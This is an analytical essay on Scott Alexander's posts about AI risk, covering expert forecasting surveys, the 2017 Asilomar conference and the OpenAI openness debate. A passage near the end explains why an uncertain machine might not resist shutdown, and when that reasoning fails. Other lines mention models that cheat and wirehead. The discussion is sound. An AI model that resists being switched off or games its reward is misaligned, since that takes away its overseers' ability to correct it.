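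The two surveys also defined "high-level machine intelligence" differently. Müller and Bostrom's definition required a machine only to match a typical human in most professions, while Grace and colleagues' required unaided machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues' respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening within 45 years of the 2016 survey, or by 2061. Alexander wrote 2062 because he counted from 2017, the year of the paper.

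Alexander found the later date confusing, since nearly everyone agreed that AI had progressed faster than expected since 2012. The stricter definition could explain it, but he thought it more likely that Grace's sample was more mainstream. He noted that the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had said 2050. The way the teams asked for dates probably also contributed. Müller and Bostrom named a probability, such as 50%, and asked for the year. Grace and colleagues did this with some respondents, but gave others a number of years and asked for the probability. According to the regression in Grace's paper, people who had to name a year expected AI roughly 30% sooner. Müller and Bostrom's method would therefore have produced earlier dates even with the same people and definition.

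### How a change of wording moved the date by 77 years

Grace and colleagues also asked a smaller group when it would be possible to automate every occupation, with machines doing the work better and more cheaply than people. With the question put this way, the forecast for a 50% chance moved to 122 years, or 2138 (Alexander gives 2139).

The respondents put the automation of all jobs 77 years after high-level machine intelligence. This is a framing effect, and the order of the dates makes it especially strange. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

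Alexander concluded that it was hard to argue that AI experts "actually have a strong opinion on this". He was right, but he went a little further than the evidence when he wrote that their statements contradict each other "and quite often themselves". Most respondents were asked about tasks, and a smaller group about jobs. The gap between the two groups' answers shows that wording has a strong effect, but it doesn't show that any individual researcher gave contradictory answers. He also wrote that the experts gave full automation a 20% chance by 2037, but the figure in the revised version of the paper is 10%.

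Other differences between respondents were almost as large. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America gave it an even chance within 74. Alexander left this out but made a similar point using a graph of individual forecasts, in which some people were practically certain of AI by 2035 and others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. He wrote that "a few dozen" experts were completely certain of human-level AI before 2050. The paper doesn't give that number, and the graph shows only a random selection of respondents. But even one such expert is enough to refute the claim he was answering, that no serious researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050.

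### What the researchers said about risk

Grace and colleagues addressed risk by quoting part of Stuart Russell's article for Edge and asking a sample of AI researchers to judge its argument. Alexander had also used the article in his 2015 list, where he presented Russell's warning as the view of one eminent researcher.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem 11%, not important 19%, moderately important 31%, important 34%, among the most important in the field 5% |
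| How valuable is work on it now, compared with other problems in the field? | Much less 22%, less 41%, equally 28%, more 7%, much more 1.4% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in the field? | Much easier 7%, easier 19%, as hard 42%, harder 23%, much harder 10% |
| Should society give AI safety research more or less priority than now? | Much less 5%, less 6%, no change 41%, more 35%, much more 12% |

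Alexander copied these figures correctly but left out the row on difficulty. He described the 70% who chose one of the top three answers to the first question as agreeing with "the basic argument that there's a risk", though nearly half of them had called the problem only moderately important. Of all respondents, 39% rated it important or higher.

The 47% who wanted more safety research (48% in the paper's text, presumably because of rounding) were also endorsing something broader than work on Russell's problem. The question defined safety research as work to minimise the potential risks of AI rather than to make it more capable, so someone worried about self-driving car crashes could have answered "more".

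Respondents gave a median probability of 5% to an outcome that was "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)", a figure that later made headlines. This means that at least half of them put the chance at 5% or more, not that 5% of researchers expected extinction. The wording could also cover disasters that people survive. The median probability of an extremely good outcome was 20%.

One entry in Alexander's list of these medians is wrong, at least according to the revised paper. He gave 40% for a neutral outcome, but the paper gives 20%. The paper's medians therefore add up to 80% rather than his 100%, which is possible because medians need not total 100%.

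He then compared the column with the answers of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, who had put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8%, and judged the two "pretty much the same". But the column gave medians, and the 8% was an average. A minority of very high answers raises an average a great deal and hardly moves a median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. If the 2016 answers were spread out even roughly as widely, Grace's respondents were more worried than the most-cited authors had been.

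### Three beliefs and 14 per cent

Alexander thought these answers were inconsistent. He read the survey as showing that 50% of experts saw at least a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, 40% thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than not, and 70% accepted Russell's point. Multiplying these shares, he estimated that 14% believed AI "might be soon, superintelligent, and hostile", yet only 5% ranked the problem among the most important in the field.

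Multiplying is correct only if the beliefs are independent, so that people who expect AI soon are no more and no less likely than others to expect an explosion. Alexander said that he lacked the individual answers and could not rule out a perverse pattern. Without independence the limits are

lowest possible overlap = 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.7 − 2 = −0.4, which means 0%

highest possible overlap = the smallest of the three shares = 40%.

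The true figure could be anywhere between the two. Grace, who had the individual answers, wrote the same day in *Some survey results!* that her spreadsheet had 344 columns and that much of it wasn't in the paper. But respondents had received random subsets of the questions, so even the spreadsheet could not have settled the question for every respondent.

The 50% is also not a count of people. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, and the average reached 10% after nine years. It would have done so if every researcher had given AI a 10% chance of arriving by then, but also if one in ten had been certain of it and the others had ruled it out, in which case only a tenth of them would have thought the chance was at least 10%.

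The 40% figure depends on the survey question used. Alexander added the 29% who thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be correct to half of the 21% who rated its chances as about even. But when Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 10%, and three-quarters of respondents said 25% or less. Alexander noticed the mismatch and could not explain it. Respondents may have accepted the argument "broadly" while still expecting the process to take more than two years.

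Alexander's puzzle nearly disappears with stricter readings of the same table. At most 25% thought such a fast takeoff more likely than not, and 39% called Russell's problem important. Multiplying as Alexander did gives 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.39, or about 5%, which is also the share who put the problem among the most important in the field. The match is a coincidence, because this calculation has the same faults as his. But it does show how little evidence there was of a large group who held all three beliefs and were still unconcerned.

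At the end of the post, Alexander thanked the survey's authors for being diligent, helpful, intelligent, wonderful and "(of course) sexy", then added that he might have forgotten to mention that the lead author was his girlfriend. The disclosure was joking but real, and it belonged at the top. The relationship does not seem to have biased his reading much, since he was blunt about the survey's contradictions and his slips don't all favour one conclusion. He did not mention the survey's other connections to people who were worried about AI. Allan Dafoe, who had joined Russell in answering Etzioni, was one of its authors. The Future of Life Institute had helped to pay for it, and the authors thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work.

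### Why so few thought it urgent

Alexander had two explanations for researchers who accepted the arguments but not the urgency. The charitable one was that they saw a real problem ahead but little point in working on it yet. The survey's wording supports this, because Grace and colleagues asked about the value of working on the problem "now", and 63% considered it less valuable than other problems. Most respondents also expected high-level machine intelligence to be decades away and thought a sudden takeoff unlikely. Ng held the same view in 2015, and it directly counters Alexander's case for early work. But it is harder to reconcile with the median answer on outcomes, which gave a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. Someone who believes that has good reason to begin early, unless early work is nearly useless.

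In his other, less kind explanation, he compared the researchers with people who agree that the poor need food more than they themselves need luxuries, and that their money could buy food, but keep buying luxuries because stopping "would be a lot of work and make me look really weird". This explains why a researcher might not change fields, but it does not explain the survey answers well, because ticking "much more valuable" took no work and the answers were confidential. People may still rate a problem low to avoid an awkward conclusion about their own careers, but the survey did not test this.

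A more ordinary explanation is that many respondents had no settled view. A third of them had thought little or very little about when such AI would arrive, and the survey took about twelve minutes. Someone who first meets Russell's argument on a questionnaire may find it reasonable, put 5% beside "extremely bad", and never connect the two answers. I would also expect such respondents to show the framing effect. I don't think hypocrisy is needed to explain the numbers, and Alexander had written a few paragraphs earlier that expecting the experts to make sense might be giving them too much credit.

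### The forecasts seen from 2026

Researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within nine years, a period that ended in 2025, or in 2026 by Alexander's count. This hasn't happened, but that doesn't make the forecast wrong, since things with a 10% chance usually don't happen. Only the people who were confident of an early date were clearly wrong.

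The narrower milestones are a better test, and Grace and colleagues had hoped to use them that way. Respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be reached within ten years, but each question went to only a few dozen people.

| Milestone | People asked | Even chance, years from 2016 | Alexander's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds, better than the best players | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| Poker, well enough to win the World Series | 37 | 3.6 | 4 |
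| High-school history essay | 42 | 9.6 | 10 |
| New York Times best-seller | 27 | 33 | 26 |
| Publishable mathematical research | 31 | 43.4 | "nearly fifty" |
| The job of AI researcher | not given | 80 to 124, by region | 80 |

AI became skilled enough at poker about when the respondents expected, although nobody has entered a program in the World Series. In 2019 a program beat leading professionals at six-player poker, a result published as "Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker", which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites. The respondents expected AI to write an essay that would earn high grades and pass a plagiarism detector by early 2026, and language models could do so about three years sooner. They expected AI to beat professional testers on all the old Atari games by 2025, and the program Agent57 had passed the usual human benchmark by 2020.

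The respondents' forecasts about physical work were less accurate. They expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could by then.

Mathematics is the most striking case. The surveyed researchers' forecast gave an even chance that by 2059 an AI would routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for the top journals, and also choose which theorems to prove. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites this release. Computers have checked many of the proofs, and OpenAI has warned that others could contain errors. Journals have had no time to referee the papers, and it is unclear to what extent the model chose which theorems to prove. Even if the milestone is still a few years away, the forecast was about thirty years too late.

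The respondents thought their own job, AI research, would be the hardest to automate. Alexander made fun of this but also offered a sympathetic explanation, that they knew every difficulty of research from daily experience but had only a vague idea of what writing a best-seller involves. His post gives their forecast as 80 years, which matches the figure for respondents educated in Europe. The figure was 109 years for those educated in Asia and 124 for those educated in North America. The forecast still has most of a century to run, but companies are already trying to automate AI research.

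*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* describes one program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at changing itself, but this alone does not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration. Interviews with 25 leading researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found them divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all. Horvitz, whom reporters had quoted as a sceptic in 2015, is now a co-author, with Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, of Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

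### The surveys since

Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical each time, although from 2023 invitations went to authors at six publication venues instead of two.

| Survey | People counted | Even chance: every task | Even chance: every occupation | Median chance of extinction or similar |
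|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The 2022 figure comes from *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. AI Impacts didn't publish the fourth survey until September 2026, more than eighteen months after collecting the answers. The fullest account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

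The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in the first survey to 18 in the fourth, eight years later. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The framing effect has appeared in every round. The gap between the dates given for tasks and for occupations was 105 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, so 2042 is only one of the two dates researchers gave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed experts chosen in a different way in April and May 2026. Their median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming that it comes before 2100. The institute's definition excludes mainly physical jobs, which should have made the date earlier than 2042.

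Alexander had hoped that the next survey would "break the 50% mark" on safety research. By 2023 researchers broadly agreed that society should prioritise it more, and in the fourth survey 72% said so. This prediction has held up better than any other in the post, and for roughly the reason he gave, that AI would be more advanced and people would have thought about it longer.

Worry has grown more slowly and less evenly. In the fourth survey, researchers gave an average probability of about 18% to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. 51% gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it at least 25%. They were split almost equally over the pace of AI development. Portfolio reports that 34% would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if the pace stayed the same. More of them were seriously concerned about fake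 information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%).

A separate academic team, O'Donovan and colleagues, surveyed an even larger group in 2025. Portfolio describes what is apparently the same study, in which only 3% of more than 4,000 researchers named existential risk when an open question asked for their main concern. This result is more consistent with the AI Impacts figures than it seems, because a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still think first of misinformation or jobs when nobody has mentioned catastrophe. It is also close to Alexander's 2017 finding that 5% put Russell's problem among the most important in the field.

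### Objections to the surveys

Critics have objected most often to the response rate, which fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written before the fourth set of results came out. She cited an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict a rate of about 10% for a mailing of this size, and noted that O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. Her rate is respectable by comparison, but the results could still be biased. If the 85% who didn't answer in 2023 had all put the risk at zero, the true median would have been zero.

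Grace has some evidence that unworried researchers did not stay away from her 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Her strongest evidence concerns respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of AI smarter than people. Their median for extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%, so high turnout among committed worriers does not explain the result. We still can't know what the majority who didn't respond think. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), selection may also favour researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the forecast dates too early.

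The team that ran the fourth survey thought it under-represented researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts collects names. Some current and former researchers at these companies have publicly given high estimates of the chance of human extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10% and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind, at about half. Both spoke in an interview series whose makers admit that the people who agreed to take part were mostly those with something to say.

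A second group of criticisms concerns the wording of the questions. Scientific American opened its account of the 2023 survey with a series of headlines about researchers seeing a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The questions covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Grace listed this wording among the survey's real weaknesses. She admitted that literal extinction may have made up only a small part of respondents' 5%, and that some had written in about other disasters.

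Grace was less persuaded by the suggestion that people say 5% when they mean something tiny. Karger and colleagues (2023) had given one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower. Grace replied that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, and that researchers who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest. Her point about rounding is a good one, but the lightning examples may have changed what people believed as well as how they wrote it down. If so, the estimates are weak forecasts, because the beliefs behind them changed so much in response to so little.

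Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates. One reason she gives for collecting them is that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried. If that were true, she wrote, the public could take comfort from it. Whether the median researcher really means 5% or 2% hardly matters for checking that assumption.

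## How the posts travelled and whom they reached

A confidential survey can show what researchers think as a group without showing any of them what a particular colleague thinks. That may have mattered a good deal in 2015. Alexander's list quoted Stuart Russell's report that senior people who had "never publicly evinced any concern" privately believed the field had to take the issue very seriously. If Russell was right, each of them could hear no concern from the others and conclude that no one else was worried.

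This silence can be misleading. Suppose ten researchers in a department are worried, but most will say so only after enough colleagues have. The first will speak up alone, the second needs to hear one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the first researcher also needs to hear one other person, nobody speaks, even though all ten are as worried as before. A journalist could then interview the whole department and honestly report finding no worry.

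A list of eminent names could help a department where some researchers are worried but shy about saying so, because they could cite the people on it, even if the list doesn't show how common worry is. It would not help a department where nobody is worried. Russell did not name his colleagues or say how many there were, so his remark doesn't show which kind of department was more typical.

### What Alexander saw at Asilomar

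In January 2017 Alexander attended a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, which the Future of Life Institute organised as a sequel to its 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. He described it the next month in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He had tried to get out of going because he had never programmed anything more complicated than "HELLO WORLD", but the organisers said they wanted people from many fields. He shared a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and a UN chemical weapons inspector who had argued with Saddam Hussein.

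Alexander called the conference partly "a coming-out party" for research into AI safety. The audience especially liked a talk that urged the field to end the taboo on the subject. It included the story of a postdoc who hid his interest from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly researching the subject too. Nobody can check the story, because the conference discouraged people from reporting who had said what, and Alexander named neither man. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that there were many such pairs.

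Alexander then explained how he thought the conference had made the subject acceptable. The organisers offered free food and a few days of talk about autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and the threat to human Go players' jobs, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. People could tell their friends that they were going out of concern for the Go players, and had listened to Elon Musk on superintelligence only because they were already there. Prestigious researchers, many of them public sceptics, heard prestigious speakers call for an end to the taboo and heard the audience applaud. People then talked about the "lucrative grants" they had received for work in the area.

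According to Alexander, all this created common knowledge that everyone thought research on goal alignment was valuable, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Common knowledge is what everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. Alexander was joking, but he was also conceding that the agreement might not have been real. Applause can convince each doubter in a room that he is the only one, so the pressure that had kept worried researchers quiet could now keep sceptics quiet.

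The audience was also not neutral. The Future of Life Institute had held a two-day workshop for its grant recipients just before the main conference, so they were probably well represented among those applauding. Alexander did check for this kind of bias among the economists at Asilomar, most of whom believed that robots were already putting people out of work. When a friend reminded him that economists who go to AI conferences might be a biased sample, he looked up a standing panel of economists and found that it leaned the same way, with less certainty. He had no comparable check for AI researchers until Grace's survey came out four months later. Most researchers in that survey rated work on Russell's problem below other work in the field, contrary to the impression Asilomar gave.

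In his explanation, Alexander credited a mixed programme, famous speakers and grant money, and did not mention blog posts. But his blog had reached at least one of the famous people there, the philosopher David Chalmers. While Alexander was wondering how to introduce himself, Chalmers came over and asked whether he was the guy who wrote Slate Star Codex.

At the end of the conference, the guests debated a set of principles for ethical AI. Alexander thought most of them were "generic platitudes", such as that everybody should benefit from AI. A Harvard philosophy professor calmly led Alexander's table to what seemed the right answers, but Alexander's girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

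One of his readers, TheWackademic, compared the 2017 conference with a more famous one at Asilomar in 1975, where biologists agreed not to perform certain experiments with recombinant DNA. He said that laboratories now do these experiments routinely, that the danger was practically nil, and that the meeting had "put on a good show for the public" while delaying some science. Another reader quoted the biologist Sydney Brenner, who joked that under the resulting American guidelines DNA from a lion would need stricter containment than DNA from a pussycat. A third, Murphy, defended the biologists, who could not yet read a genome and had good reason to be careful with pathogens. Murphy's reply is the better one, since a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist. But the comparison also shows how little the AI researchers had agreed to, because the biologists gave up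 experiments while nobody at the 2017 conference seems to have given up anything.

### What the researchers taught Alexander

The notes also introduced the blog's readers to current research, some of which contradicted what Alexander had told them before. In the FAQ, five months earlier, he had answered "No" when asked whether people could simply turn off a misbehaving superintelligence, but at Asilomar he heard about machines that might not resist being turned off.

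The idea is to stop treating the reward as the machine's goal. The machine would instead treat it as information about a goal that it understands only imperfectly. Suppose such a machine is considering a plan that it thinks has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If people know which kind of plan it is and will switch the machine off when the plan is bad, letting them decide has an expected value of

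0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

So the machine does better by its own standards if it leaves the switch alone. Alexander explained this without the numbers and noted that it conflicted with Omohundro's argument that machines would naturally protect themselves. He added that such a machine might not wirehead either, because it would have no reason to believe that people wanted it to seize the reward.

The reasoning fails if the machine is already certain of its goal, since it then has nothing to learn from people. It also fails if the machine thinks people are worse judges of the plan than it is, and a machine much more intelligent than its makers might well think this. The technical people at the conference thought the idea was possible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up. Alexander took this as a perfect example of Bostrom's argument for starting early. It is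 a better example than those he had used in 2015, because the researchers could say what would have to change and why changing it late would be difficult.

A related approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a goal from behaviour. A machine could learn people's values by watching them, so nobody would have to write those values down. Alexander saw two difficulties. The first was that people often act against their values, though a machine could perhaps learn from their moral statements as well. The second was that people don't have a single consistent measure of what they want. A machine built on the assumption that they do might come up with a measure that predicted human behaviour very well but was nothing like human morality.

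He also returned with more interest in politics. Some of the political scientists and lawyers were thinking about arms races, in which two teams close to superintelligence both skip safety tests because the winner takes everything. Alexander concluded that this suggested a need for regulation within countries and cooperation between them. Less than two years before, he had agreed that people who demanded bans on AI research were idiots, and had asked only for a couple of bright people to work on the problem. Regulation went further than that request, though it stopped short of a ban.

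### Copies and citations

The 2015 list began to spread immediately. When Krakovna presented it to the Future of Life Institute's readers on 24 May, she quoted Alexander's conditions for choosing the researchers and his claim that sceptics and believers hardly differed. She left out all twelve names and everything the researchers had said. The only people her post mentions as worried are Musk, Hawking and Gates, and she asked what AI researchers thought because those three were prominent in the press. Readers who did not click through to the blog therefore learned that prestigious researchers had made strong statements, and that everybody more or less agreed, but did not see any of the statements.

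Her post also doesn't show that the list had reached a new audience, because the institute existed to work on these risks, its people had helped Alexander with the list, and its readers were presumably already interested. LessWrong carries a copy of the list too. Somebody there still thought the FAQ useful enough as an introduction to add notes about GPT-4 to it. This suggests that newcomers were still reading it seven years later, though it doesn't show how many.

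People also used the list in arguments. In one online exchange, somebody claimed that most AI researchers thought a catastrophe would require a long series of unlikely events. An opponent replied that most AI researchers had never studied the risk, so their opinions were as irrelevant as those of sailors on global warming. He then cited Alexander's list of notable AI researchers who took the risk seriously, and named Schmidhuber as his favourite. This is inconsistent unless he can explain why Schmidhuber's opinion is relevant when most AI researchers' opinions are not.

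The list did not persuade the sceptic, who asked why the opinions of safety researchers should count if they had done no practical AI research, objected to what looked like an orthodoxy, and said goodbye. This is a single quarrel, and people who argue online rarely announce that they have changed their minds. But it shows how a citation can spread without persuading anyone, since the person who cited the list already agreed with it.

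### An attack on OpenAI's plans

The best documented case of a post reaching people who built AI is that of *Should AI Be Open?* On 11 December 2015, a group that included Musk, Sam Altman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Six days later, Alexander argued in the post that their plan to give their work away might help to destroy humanity.

He began with a fable set in 1920, in which some far-sighted people worry that a single nation will get the atomic bomb and rule the world. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a small mistake in building it blows up the hemisphere. To prevent a monopoly, they mail the instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

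The founders of OpenAI had told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs in many hands would be safer than one. Levy asked whether this would help Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good, and that their many AIs would restrain the occasional bad one. Alexander replied that Dr. Evil was not the danger, and that he would "cry tears of joy and declare victory" if anyone at all could control the first superintelligence.

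He instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral will win any fair race, because testing takes time. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the least careful developer sets the pace for everyone.

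The strength of the argument depends on how fast AI passes the human level and whether people can control it. Combining these gives four cases, of which Alexander discussed three.

| | People can control the AI | People can't yet control the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Openness helps, by preventing a monopoly | Not discussed |
| Fast takeoff | Dr. Evil could seize power, so don't publish | Dr. Amoral destroys everyone, so don't publish |

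He passed over the fourth case because he expected slow progress to leave people time to "tweak and fine-tune" their AIs until they cooperated. AI has since developed most like this case, with rapid but not sudden progress and models that still sometimes cheat. Openness here lets outside researchers study a published model and find its faults, but it also lets careless people copy the model and remove any safeguards. The fable of the Model T bomb doesn't help weigh these effects, because the explosion it describes destroys a hemisphere and teaches nobody anything useful.

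Alexander used an early version of the FAQ's scales to argue that a fast takeoff was likely. It ran from 1 for a nematode worm to 100 for a modern human, with a cow at 90 and a chimp at 99. He suggested that once researchers had an AI as clever as a cow, they might reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by adding another zero to the number of neurons. In 2017 he largely gave up this view of the distance between chimps, people and geniuses, and the case against openness is much weaker without it.

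The post is weakest on concentrated power. Alexander thought that competitors would catch up with any company that dominated AI, as Apple and Google had caught up with Microsoft, and that the government would break up one that grew too strong. He wrote "Fine" about the possibility that Google would secretly build an AI more powerful than the government and take over the world. He would prefer constitutional government, but he did not think losing it was on the same scale as extinction. Extinction is worse, but he also had to compare how likely the two outcomes were, and he said much less about likelihood.

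Alexander ended by admitting that OpenAI's founders might know something he didn't. Many of them had read Bostrom and were deeply worried, so he feared that OpenAI was "an act of desperation" in a race that was already getting out of control. He hoped they had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

### The emails of 2 January 2016

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk a link to "Should AI Be Open?" sixteen days after it appeared. He wrote that publishing AI research was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. He said the post, which he was sure Musk had seen, put some of the more obvious points well, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

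Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder. Sutskever summarised the post's argument that, if there was a hard takeoff and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He added that as they got closer to building AI it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup".

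The exchange is well documented. OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's answer and Musk's "Yup" on 5 March 2024, in a reply to a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of abandoning its mission. It released the emails with the link sender's name hidden, as a transcript by sdan (2024) shows. Hassabis's name came out when the case went to trial. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), The Verge's guide to the documents, lists the emails as Exhibit 516, released on 1 May 2026, and identifies Hassabis and the blog. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reprints them with his name. Some times differ between the copies, but they agree if the clocks were in different American time zones. In that case, Hassabis wrote at 8:12 a.m. Californian time, Musk forwarded the message six minutes later, Sutskever replied at 9:06, and Musk agreed at 9:11.

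Sutskever's summary is accurate enough to show that he had understood the post, though he described Dr. Amoral as unscrupulous and Alexander had made him only careless. The other exhibits make it unlikely that the post talked OpenAI out of being open, because the founders were already planning the kind of process Alexander hoped for. In October 2015, two months before the post, Altman had proposed a "Safety Board" to act as a second key for releasing anything that might be dangerous. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that could compromise the safety of humanity. Alexander was attacking the founders' public position, since Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

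Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term "for recruitment purposes", a reason unrelated to Dr. Evil. OpenAI quoted his answer in the text of its reply to Musk but ended the quotation just before those words.

Hassabis was not a neutral judge of the post either. Musk had suggested calling OpenAI "Freemind", as the opposite of what he saw as DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", and in 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create a dictatorship with advanced AI. Alexander had been unsure what future the founders were trying to prevent. It was largely a victory for Hassabis, who had sent them the post. Hassabis had been concerned about safety for years and may have believed the whole argument, but it also suited him as a reply to a new rival that was hiring from the same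 small pool of researchers.

OpenAI did become much less open, but the reasons given in two later emails were financial. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned that a laboratory too poor to compete with Google would only be helping Google "for free" by publishing. In October 2020, after OpenAI had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3, Altman told Musk that OpenAI could not keep up with DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them. Alexander's argument may have made secrecy easier to justify, but nobody in the 2016 exchange said that the post had changed his mind.

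### Readers, and people who changed their minds

The posts reached some influential people. A leading AI developer recommended one of them, another summarised it correctly, and a famous philosopher recognised its author. The New Yorker in 2020 and the New York Times in 2021 reported on the blog's following in Silicon Valley. Alexander also wrote about psychiatry, politics and statistics, so engineers who followed the blog might have come for those subjects and not read these posts.

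Comment counts give a rough idea of how much interest there was in AI. "Should AI Be Open?" drew 798 comments and the Asilomar notes drew 480. These are large numbers for a blog, but a few people in a long argument can write dozens of comments. The 3,627 participants in the persuasion experiment give a better minimum for the size of the audience. Almost all of them had heard of the debate before, and their views shifted by about half a point out of ten.

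That experiment is also the only one of these sources that measures a change of opinion, and it tested the FAQ, not the list or the post about OpenAI. No comparable study exists of the posts' effect on careers. To show that they drew people into safety research, someone would have to ask researchers what first interested them and what they would have done otherwise, because a person who enjoyed Alexander's blog in 2015 was quite likely to come across Bostrom's book, LessWrong or Wait But Why as well. Many such readers would correctly credit several of these.

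Tim Urban wrote his Wait But Why essay for people with no particular interest in AI, whereas Alexander's 2015 list makes most sense to somebody who has already heard the claim that real experts aren't worried. After his experiment, Alexander recommended Urban's essay to beginners over his own.

Nearly all the routes that can be traced run through people who read English-language blogs and had some connection with Silicon Valley, LessWrong or the Future of Life Institute. None leads to governments or to the ordinary machine learning researchers in Grace's survey, who may never have heard of Slate Star Codex. Alexander noticed another gap at Asilomar, where most guests were American or European. Some of them thought an arms race might one day have to be stopped by scientists talking to one another, and realised they had few contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. He ended that part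 of his notes by asking any Chinese or Russian AI scientists reading them to get in touch.
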